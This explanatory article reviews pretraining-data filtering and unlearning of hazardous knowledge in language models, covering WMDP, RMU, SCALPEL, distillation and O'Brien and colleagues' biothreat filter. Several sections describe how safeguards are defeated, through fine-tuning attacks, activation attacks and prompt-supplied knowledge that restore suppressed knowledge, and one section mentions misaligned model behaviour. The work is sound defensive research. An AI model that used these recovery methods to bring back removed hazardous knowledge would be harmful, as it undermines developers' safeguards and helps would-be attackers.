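# Filtering dangerous facts and general methods out of language-model training data

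## What a training-data filter does, and the two kinds of target

Training-data filtering means removing some of the text a language model learns from, so that the model never learns a particular fact or skill. In biology, the best-studied case, researchers have had fair success in keeping specialised facts about viruses and laboratory work out of a model, because a limited set of documents contains those facts. General methods of reasoning look harder to filter out, because people use them in all sorts of text, mostly without naming them, and a capable model might work one out by itself.

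### From corpus to model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. The weights start out random. Training software measures the probability the model gives to each actual next token in real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris", the adjustment makes "Paris" a little more likely after those words. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, the adjustment also changes its predictions for many other sentences.

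Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus that developers have already collected and cleaned. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and feedback on its answers.

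Data filtering is a step in cleaning the training data, in which developers remove documents, or parts of documents, before the model trains on them. They use software because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a typical pipeline for biology. It first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, and the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of them skipped further checks. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, then scored the rest, and the pipeline removed any document that scored above a set threshold. Filters can also remove smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so that an article on growing vegetables could lose a line about salmonella and keep the rest.

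### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training happens after pretraining. Developers train the model on dangerous questions paired with refusals until it learns to decline such questions. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a cleverly worded prompt or further training can bring it out.

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill. The developer needs a forget domain, which the method should remove, and a retain domain, which it should leave intact. The same two terms apply to filters. Unlearning is difficult because no particular weight holds a particular fact. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that engineers cannot find and delete an item in a model the way they delete a row in a database. They can train a new model from scratch on a corpus without the unwanted data,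 which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning. This amounts to filtering the data late, and it requires a second training run.

Even then, the model may keep the concept that the removed examples illustrated. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a drawing of simple shapes. A model retrained without two circles and a star still handles circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain in the training set, but it gets the star wrong. Removing the influence of given examples and removing the concept behind them are separate goals, and they coincide only when the examples include every instance of the concept.

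In practice, developers combine methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining filter for sexual content and sensitive personal data, plus a separate round of safety training on the finished base model. It lists filters tailored to individual harms as a plan for later models.

### Counting what a filter catches

Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 documents, of which 100 are targets. A filter flags 150 documents, and 90 of these really are targets.

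- Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are targets: 90 out of 150, or 60%.

The filter therefore removes 60 harmless documents along with the 90 targets, and misses ten targets. The developer can lower the threshold to catch more. If the filter then flags 400 documents, including 98 of the targets, recall rises to 98%, precision falls to about 25%, and the number of harmless documents removed rises from 60 to 302. Real filters face the same tradeoff. According to the figures in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), one published filter reached 98% recall at only 44% precision and removed more than 8% of the training data.

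A filter with high recall can still leave many target documents in the training data. In a corpus of 500 million documents with the same proportion of targets, a filter with 98% recall would miss 100,000 targets.

Both measures also depend on someone being able to say which documents are targets. That is reasonable for a page on virus genetics. But a developer wants to remove any text that makes the model better at the forbidden task, and Rathi and Radford point out that some of this text contains none of the forbidden knowledge. A classifier that looks for the knowledge will let such text through, and the recall figure will not include these misses.

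### Narrow facts and diffuse methods

How hard a target is to filter depends on how many documents contain it, how recognisable those documents are, and whether a model can infer it from the rest of the training data.

A narrow fact is a specific piece of information that few documents state and that a model cannot infer from the other documents. A diffuse method is a general procedure that a large share of documents use, illustrate or imply, often without naming it. In favourable cases, a narrow fact is easy to recognise as well as rare, because specialised facts tend to appear among specialised words, but the definition does not require this. The table gives rough answers for five targets, several of which need qualifying.

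| Target | Documents that carry it | Recognisable? | Inferable from the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory detail | Few | Mostly, by technical vocabulary | Seldom |
| A password | Usually few, sometimes over a thousand | Yes, if it has a standard format | No |
| A programming language | A small share of a huge corpus | Very | Partly, from other languages |
| Multiplication | A great many | Sometimes | Probably |
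| Reasoning backwards from a goal | A great many | Hardly | Probably |

The laboratory detail comes closest to a purely narrow fact. One of O'Brien and colleagues' harmless sample questions is which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer appears in research papers and specialist textbooks rather than in novels or football reports. Researchers had to establish it by experiment, and a general grasp of biology would not be enough to work it out.

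A random password is the hardest kind of fact to infer, since no other text helps anyone guess it. But passwords are not always rare in training data. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned 2.67 billion web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and found 11,908 working passwords and access keys spread over 2.76 million pages. Of these secrets, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. A scanner can find such strings because many services give their keys a fixed format. However, telling a live key from a dummy required a login attempt, and a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence has no format to search for.

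A programming language takes up more of the data, but its documents are still easy to spot. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, searched web text for syntax that occurs only in Rust, a language for systems software, and marked 0.22% of the text, which would be 2.2 billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. Their simple classifier read only the opening of each document, and tightening its threshold was enough to reduce Rust to 3% of its original density. The same classifier could reduce Chinese to 1%, presumably because the script is easy to recognize, but astronomy only to 10%.

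Filtering out nearly all the Rust removed only part of the skill. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights), trained with only 3% of the Rust left in its corpus, predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for a model trained on the full corpus and at the same general level of progress. Some of that 52% must come from the leftover Rust and some, very likely, from other languages with similar constructions, but this comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed.

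Multiplication appears in many kinds of text, often unmarked. A multiplication sign or the word "times" marks some instances, but an invoice for three chairs at £40 with a total of £120 contains a multiplication and no marker. A filter that caught most instances would have to remove much of the text about commerce, cookery and science. Multiplication of whole numbers is also repeated addition, so the rest of arithmetic practically implies it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides some evidence that models can infer a rule from examples alone. Researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on input and output pairs from unnamed functions, and the model could then often write down the function. However, it had already learned arithmetic in pretraining, so it was recognising familiar operations. Inferring the rule would be harder for a model that had never been trained on multiplication.

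Reasoning backwards from a goal has hardly any vocabulary of its own. A cook who wants to eat at seven counts back to when the oven must go on, and fictional detectives, chess commentators and project managers reason in much the same way. Explicit statements of the rule are short (start from the end and ask what has to come just before it), and a classifier might catch a fair number of them. But so many documents that use the rule without stating it would get through any realistic filter that a model would hardly need to infer the method from unrelated text.

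### Where the answers come apart

It is useful to place these cases on a single scale from rare, recognisable and isolated to common, unmarked and implied, but these properties do not always occur together. A key that occurs 57,029 times in a corpus is common but still impossible to infer. An obscure purification procedure that three papers describe is a method in the ordinary sense, but filtering it is like filtering a narrow fact.

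A model can learn a fact that no training document states. In another experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, researchers trained GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and invented names such as "City 50337". No document identified the city, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The model could still answer questions about the city's country and food with the answers one would give for Paris. Judged by the number of documents stating it, this fact is as narrow as possible, but a filter looking for such statements would have had nothing to flag. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated hidden structures, so the result does not show that every censored fact will leak in this way.

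Ordinary facts can be hard to remove too. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without the text that supports particular facts, which it identifies by how often the two entities in a fact occur together. Filtering lowered accuracy on the supported facts by only 3.7 percentage points in one corpus and 3.2 in another. In the Wikipedia corpus, the full model had learned just 261 facts, out of 3,221, that the filtered model missed. The small difference may partly reflect the test, since a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. But the result also suggests that models can learn a fact without the sentences that state it.

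Bogen and colleagues reach a similar view through theory. They distinguish observed information, such as a training sentence that gives Susan's phone number, from latent information, which a model can derive. For example, if Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos will presumably be in Philadelphia on Thursday. They also describe higher-order concepts, such as mathematical reasoning. They treat latent information and higher-order concepts as a spectrum of complexity and decline to say where one becomes the other. The difference between narrow facts and diffuse methods is likewise a matter of degree, so it is more useful for a developer to ask the three questions about each target than to argue over its label.

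### Propensities

Propensities differ from both kinds of target. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines them as systematic tendencies in model behaviour, such as biases and stylistic preferences. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to reason backwards from a goal but seldom do so unprompted. Rudeness, flattery and a readiness to help with harmful requests are also propensities.

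Filters seem to work less well on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact does and comes from a small subset of documents. That was a conjecture to reconcile their own success with other groups' mixed results on toxic text, and they did not test it directly. Bengio and colleagues report the same general pattern, with filtering more effective against "broad domains of knowledge" than against narrower behaviours. (A broad domain in their sense can consist of thousands of narrow facts on one subject.)

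Developers can also change a model's propensities by adding text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that removing discussion of AI from the corpus reduced misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what the developers intended. Adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems, at roughly 1% of the training tokens, helped far more. Good examples may outweigh bad ones in shaping a habit, but adding text does not make a dangerous fact, such as one about a virus, less available to the model.

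### Proxy biology and sequential decision theory

Proxy biology facts lie near the narrow end of the scale. These are the harmless specialised facts that the WMDP benchmark tests, and published experiments use them as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions when each choice affects later ones, lies near the diffuse end. It covers fields from machine control to reinforcement learning, and its best-known formula, the Bellman equation, formalises planning backward from a goal, as a cook does when preparing dinner.

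## The WMDP benchmark and unlearning after training

The proxy facts in these biology experiments come from the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the questions, along with an unlearning method that makes a trained model fail many of them. The questions cover proxies for dangerous knowledge because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help people who want to cause harm.

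### Building the questions

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent to designing, building and testing it. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in, and in chemistry, from buying materials to deploying a weapon. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer along the way. The whole set of questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

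The WMDP questions test moderately hazardous knowledge, such as expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. They exclude general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do, and actual instructions for a weapon. Each question covers something that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is a component of it. The question writers assumed that a model lacking the preliminary research would also lack most of what follows from it. Where they could, they chose knowledge useful mainly for attack, since removing biosafety protocols from a model's knowledge would make it a worse assistant and no safer.

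At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists judged whether the question gave away anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The Center for AI Safety announced *The WMDP Benchmark* with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The number of questions later changed, so scores from the first release are not strictly comparable with later ones.

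### What a score can show

Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out from the wording, and later researchers built subsets that correct for this. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be harmless because it may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

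A low WMDP score is reasonable evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if nobody has tried to remove that knowledge by unlearning. The evidence is weaker after unlearning, because the developer has trained the model towards a low score, and the model might still have the knowledge but be unable to express it.

Bogen and colleagues also point out that multiple-choice questions leave no room for open-ended reasoning, in which a user supplies a missing piece of information and the model continues from there. Some of the cybersecurity questions require a model to reason about program code, but most of WMDP measures whether a model knows particular facts, and nothing in it resembles a test for a general method.

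### How RMU works

The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The developer needs some forget text and some retain text.

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze the weights of one and train the other.
2. Draw a random vector **u** of length 1 and keep it fixed for the whole run. Multiply it by a scaling factor *c*.
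3. Run forget text through the training copy and measure how far its activations at one chosen layer are from *c***u**.
4. Run retain text through both copies and measure how far apart their activations are at the same layer.
5. Adjust the weights of the training copy to make both distances smaller, and repeat.

For a text of *L* tokens, with $h_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ for the activations of the training copy and the frozen copy on token *t*, the quantities to minimise are

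$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2,$$

and the total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where α sets how much the developer cares about preserving everything else.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with **u** = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10. The target is then (6, 8). A virology token with activation (1, −1) has a squared distance of 25 + 81 = 106 from the target. Training moves this activation and those of all other virology tokens towards the target, so the later layers can hardly distinguish the tokens. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in this way was enough to stop later layers from processing them.

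The forget text for biology came from research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and the forget text for cybersecurity came from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The WMDP questions were not used in training, because the aim was to remove a whole area of knowledge by training on a sample of it. The retain text came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain text, but RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Training on similar text tended to restore what the model had just unlearned. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

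The original results, on three open models of the time, were these. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

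RMU removed between 82% and 89% of the part of the biology score above 25%. The best of three older methods reduced Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%, and lowered its MMLU score by seven points. But RMU also did some damage that doesn't show up in the MMLU average. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, while those on introductory virology and computer security fell steeply. That makes sense because the altered layers have to detect hazardous text in order to scramble it, and an elementary virology question looks much more like a virology paper than like Wikipedia.

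### How removed knowledge returns

Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer, using only one question from each subject. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which alters just three layers, perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

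Later work supports that suspicion. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the method as flooding the model's internal signal with junk whenever the topic is hazardous. When the researchers removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered much but not all of its hazardous knowledge, so RMU also has some deeper effect.

Further training is the more general problem. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that unlearning methods suppress knowledge, and that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) brings it back. In two of these studies, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger examined whether unlearning removes information from the weights at all, and Jakub Łucki and others examined unlearning from an attacker's side. The new examples need not contain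 the suppressed knowledge, since Bogen and colleagues mention a case in which training on unrelated, harmless text restored a model's answers about biological hazards.

Further training after unlearning is a serious concern for a model whose weights anyone can download, but less of a concern for a company that keeps its weights private. Li and colleagues had such companies in mind. In their plan, the provider would apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers, so that nobody could train the model further.

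Newer papers partly explain why suppression is so common. Many methods lower the probability of particular answers. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this confuses forgetting a string of words with forgetting the knowledge behind it. The training does not control which other outputs become more likely, so the model may produce nonsense or invent an answer. Even the best earlier method they examined barely unlearned some items and went too far with others. Their method trains the model to have no confident answer to the unwanted question. They report average gains of about 25% and 33% over earlier methods on two families of models.

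Even a single fact can be hard to isolate. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) reports that, at the layer studied, the signal specific to a target fact was about 329 times weaker than the background knowledge mixed in with it. The paper describes a filter that blocks this signal whenever it appears, but states that the trace remains in the weights.

### Unlearning multiplication

Lee and colleagues also tried to unlearn a procedure, or something close to one, rather than facts. They generated arithmetic questions in two forms, bare equations and short word problems about marbles and cookies. They aimed to remove multiplication and division (the forget domain) while keeping addition and subtraction (the retain domain). They trained a model with 300 million parameters on all four operations mixed with English web text, about 100 million tokens in total. For comparison, they trained a second model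 from scratch with the multiplication and division questions replaced by more English. This model stands in for perfect data filtering, although the English came from educational web pages and presumably included some multiplication.

The first model answered 87% of multiplication and division questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method trained it to assign equal probability to every possible token when it saw such a question. Ten training steps reduced its score to 1.3%, but also lowered its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. RMU did worse, leaving accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and only about 62% on addition and subtraction. In a parallel experiment, where the model was meant to forget Korean and retain English, its predictions of Korean became almost random while its predictions of English hardly changed. The two experiments used different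 measures, but multiplication may well be harder to separate from addition than Korean is from English.

They then retrained the unlearned model on multiplication and division, using at most 2 million tokens. They tried ten training speeds and recorded the best result an attacker could have got at each point. The skill came back quickly. The model that had never seen the multiplication questions took considerably longer to reach the same level. (How fast a model picks up a skill it was never taught is a separate matter, which needs larger experiments.)

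The numbers to be multiplied ran only from 1 to 20, which allows 400 different pairs. A model that sees hundreds of thousands of questions could memorise the whole table, and the held-out test questions would mostly repeat pairs it had already seen in other wording. The experiment may therefore show how 400 narrow facts come back, more than how a method does. Testing the model on larger numbers than those in the training set would have distinguished the two.

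### A score of zero

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. (*Neuralyzing the Trace* uses the same name for an unrelated method.) For "mathematical computation", the model's score fell from 100% to 0%. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as before, and its average score over a broad set of tasks rose slightly, from 0.497 to 0.516.

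SCALPEL leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small add-on beside them. If a layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix $W_0$, the edited layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices and *r*, here 2, limits how many independent directions the add-on can change. Each training example has a prompt, a right answer and a wrong answer, such as "What do bees make?" with "honey" and "milk". Training reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the wrong one, while penalties keep the add-on quiet on other text.

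The 0% score may not mean that the model has lost the ability to do arithmetic. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the one wrong answer. A model that had lost the ability would have to guess, and should be right about half the time. To be wrong every time, it must either still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one or have learned some feature that the wrong answers share. (Exact ties would also count as failures.) The training objective as printed makes such a reversal likely, because its value keeps falling after the two answers become equally probable and the wrong one becomes more probable. Fu and colleagues saw a reversal in another task. When asked to complete a sentence in which Diego gives a gift to someone, the original model ranked Estelle above Diego, and the edited model ranked Diego above Estelle.

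Some of the untouched abilities also started well below 50%, so guesses are not always evenly split. Each task had only 200 to 400 examples, and a tenth of them went into the test set, so the score of zero is based on perhaps 20 to 40 questions. The broad average covered all 24 abilities, including mathematics, and the model had to write out its answers. A complete collapse from perfect arithmetic would have lowered that average by about four points, but it rose by two. Other tasks might have made up the difference, but the rise does not suggest that the model can no longer calculate.

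Mathematics was also an exception among the 24. Logical reasoning fell from 94% to 52%, which looks more like real guessing. Causal reasoning fell only from 80% to 70% and analogical reasoning from 80% to 75%, while spatial reasoning improved slightly. Fu and colleagues designed the method to study where abilities are located in a model, and they don't report trying to retrain a model. In any case, anyone who can detach the add-on can restore the original model.

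### Same answers, different weights

Lee and colleagues addressed the question about zero scores more directly in another experiment. They used their filtered model, which was trained without multiplication questions, as a teacher and trained two students to copy its predictions, a method called distillation. One student was the model that could already multiply, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost exactly, on multiplication questions and on everything else in the training mix.

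The two students and the teacher gave nearly the same answers, and all three were bad at multiplication. But when the researchers retrained them on it, the student that could once multiply recovered much faster than the teacher and the student that started from random weights, which were about equally slow. Something useful for multiplication had survived in the faster student's weights without affecting its answers, so test scores alone could not have revealed it.

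The same result points to a remedy. A developer can unlearn a skill in the ordinary, shallow way and then distill the model into a fresh one, which copies the answers and does not inherit the weights. Lee and colleagues found that such models resisted retraining far better, in some cases nearly as well as the filtered model. Because training a fresh model is expensive, they also tried damaging the old one partway. They mixed its weights θ with random noise *N*,

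$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

and repaired it by distillation. Here α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage gave more resistance and cost more to repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest the method matched filtering for 60–80% of the computing cost, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

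The gains were less clear on WMDP. A version of the method made Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, slower to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its MMLU score dropped by almost 5%. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus.

Distillation has a more basic limit for diffuse methods, such as reasoning backwards from a goal. The new model learns from whatever the old one writes. The old model can write at length about English history without multiplying anything, but it can hardly write recipes, detective stories and project plans without reasoning backwards. If those outputs still display the method, the new model will probably learn it from them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

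### What was stated and what the model generalised

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression. Removal ends the influence of a piece of training data on the weights, as retraining without it does. Suppression makes the model less likely to produce certain outputs. By these definitions, RMU and SCALPEL are suppression methods. Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other, because a suppressed fact may still be in the weights, and a model may produce something that closely resembles the data a developer removed.

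Their example of the second case is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw him recognisably because the data included people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World. The filter had not removed every image of the character, and a stricter one could have taken out the photographs as well.

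School chemistry is a harder case. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school curriculum. Every page is harmless, and none contains the formulas. A developer can therefore delete every document that states a formula and still leave a model able to work it out. Deleting the chemistry curriculum would prevent that, but the model would then know no chemistry. A developer who retrains from scratch still has to choose which documents to leave out.

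Multiplication can similarly be derived from addition. Even if filtering removed every worked multiplication example, a capable model might eventually derive the method, though Lee and colleagues' small filtered model failed to do so.

Bogen and colleagues describe how a user can also reintroduce unlearned information in a prompt, after which the model reasons with it much as if it had never been unlearned. This is easier to do with the rule for multiplying whole numbers, which fits in one sentence, than with a long laboratory protocol, which the user would first have to find.

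## Filtering biothreat text before training

Filtering ought to avoid the main weakness of unlearning, because a developer doesn't have to suppress a fact the model never trained on. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text containing the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. Such experiments are expensive, so few groups outside the large companies attempt them. The contract for all the pretraining runs in this study came to $476,000.

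### A list of words and a classifier

The filter began with a blocklist. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B processed 15,231 of the research papers that WMDP's makers had collected as forget text and extracted scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing. A second pass removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the collection in hazard-related papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, from "canarypox virus" and "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".

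For the second stage, the researchers used 198,184 labelled documents to train a classifier built on the language model ModernBERT-Large. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained on papers alone might fail to recognise the same content in a lecture or a news story. So the researchers had another Llama model rewrite papers as articles, lecture transcripts and exams, and added the rewritten versions to the training examples.

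The strong filter used only the list, removing every document that contained two or more of its terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million of 410 million. The weak filter did the same to the pretraining text, but in a shorter final stage of training it kept documents flagged by the list if the classifier cleared them. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

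Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. The weak filter removed, for example, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid pandemic, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about disguising compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how often the filters were right on the actual corpus, and the blocklist's 98% recall and 44% precision come from a labelled test set. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, which seems to have done little harm to the models' general abilities, judging by scores on general tests.

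Filtering itself was cheap. Even with the classifier at work in both stages, it added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. A final stage added 50 billion, half from the web and half from scientific papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and answers. To match the unfiltered model's token count, the filtered models trained on a little of their text twice. Since nothing else differed, O'Brien and colleagues could attribute any gap in scores to the filtering.

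Measuring the gap took some care because many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. For example, in a question about what an enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four. The researchers also showed three large models the answer options without the questions, and each model still chose correctly at least half the time. They removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868.

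They also built a harder test that shows the model no options at all. For each of the four possible answers, a program computes how probable the model finds that answer as a continuation of the question, averaged over its tokens so that long answers suffer no penalty:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where *q* is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest *s* counts as the model's choice. Questions that make no sense without options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, had to go, and 1,076 remained.

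| Model | All biology questions | Without guessable questions | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, both filtered models scored within the range expected from guessing, which for 1,076 questions is usually within about 2.6 points of 25%. With the options visible, they scored nine or ten points above chance, far more than luck would explain, so the filters had removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing in that format.

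Some of what remained is probably skill at taking tests. The researchers discarded a question only if all three large models had guessed it, so questions that two had guessed stayed in. Some of it may also be real knowledge, since it is easier to recognise a right answer than to judge it probable without seeing the alternatives. There was also less to detect on the test with hidden options, because even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it.

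The weakly filtered model's lower score does seem to reflect missing knowledge, rather than less exposure to multiple-choice questions about science. O'Brien and colleagues trained both it and the unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, after filtering the questions with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

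Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability. The strong filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points and the weak filter barely lowered them, while scores on tests of common sense and reading mostly held steady or rose. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and they concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This may be true only for subjects like virology, which are irrelevant to most of the corpus.

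These were weak models even for 2025. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta had trained on far more text, scored 72%. A model that had more knowledge, or was better at connecting facts, would be a harder test for the filter.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

Existing safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on all 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget text for biology. They went through the papers twice, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens.

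The filtered models improved but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, which is related to RMU, trains small add-ons at several layers to turn the activations for hazardous text away from their original direction. The circuit-broken model's score returned to its old level after a small amount of the same training. It even recovered after training on harmless Wikipedia articles, which did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is the clearest sign that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

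One attack that alters a model's activations directly, without changing its weights, raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but it did not work when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack worked through a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier experiments, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run costs under $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. They describe the run as enough to recover the lost performance. This is a stronger claim than the original account, in which the filtered models never quite caught up.

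O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can afford the computing for 100 training steps can almost certainly afford it for several thousand. They expect the text to be the main obstacle, since collecting and labelling papers on a hazardous subject takes experts and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They add that nobody knows how good such a collection must be for the training to work. This obstacle largely disappears for a general method, because someone who wanted to teach a model dynamic programming, the standard way of solving a long decision problem by working back from its end, could use a textbook.

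The researchers also tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other replaced the hazardous content with muddled school biology about cells. They mixed these texts into the final stage of training, expecting scores to drop further, but the scores often rose.

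Their best guess is that text resembling biology writing made the models familiar with the subject's concepts, which helped them exploit clues in the test questions. If so, even documents without correct information about a topic can improve a model's test results on that topic.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use the missing text when a user or a search tool supplied it. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of 1,000 WMDP papers. In the closed-book version, the tested model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the summary containing the answer.

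The filtered model performed close to chance without the summary and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. The small remaining difference may come from background knowledge that helps a reader make sense of a technical summary.

The open-book test is easy. The researchers asked for questions that a layperson could answer trivially from the summary, so a model needed little more than reading comprehension. Using a retrieved paper to plan and correct a laboratory procedure would be much harder, and a model that hadn't learned the surrounding biology might do it badly. The experiment does show that a filtered model can still read about the subject.

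Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped the model from using the summary but did not withstand further training, so the researchers combined the two. The combination resisted most single attacks, including prompts with 16 worked examples, which filtering alone had resisted less well. Like all their other defences, it failed when they trained the model further and then also gave it the summary.

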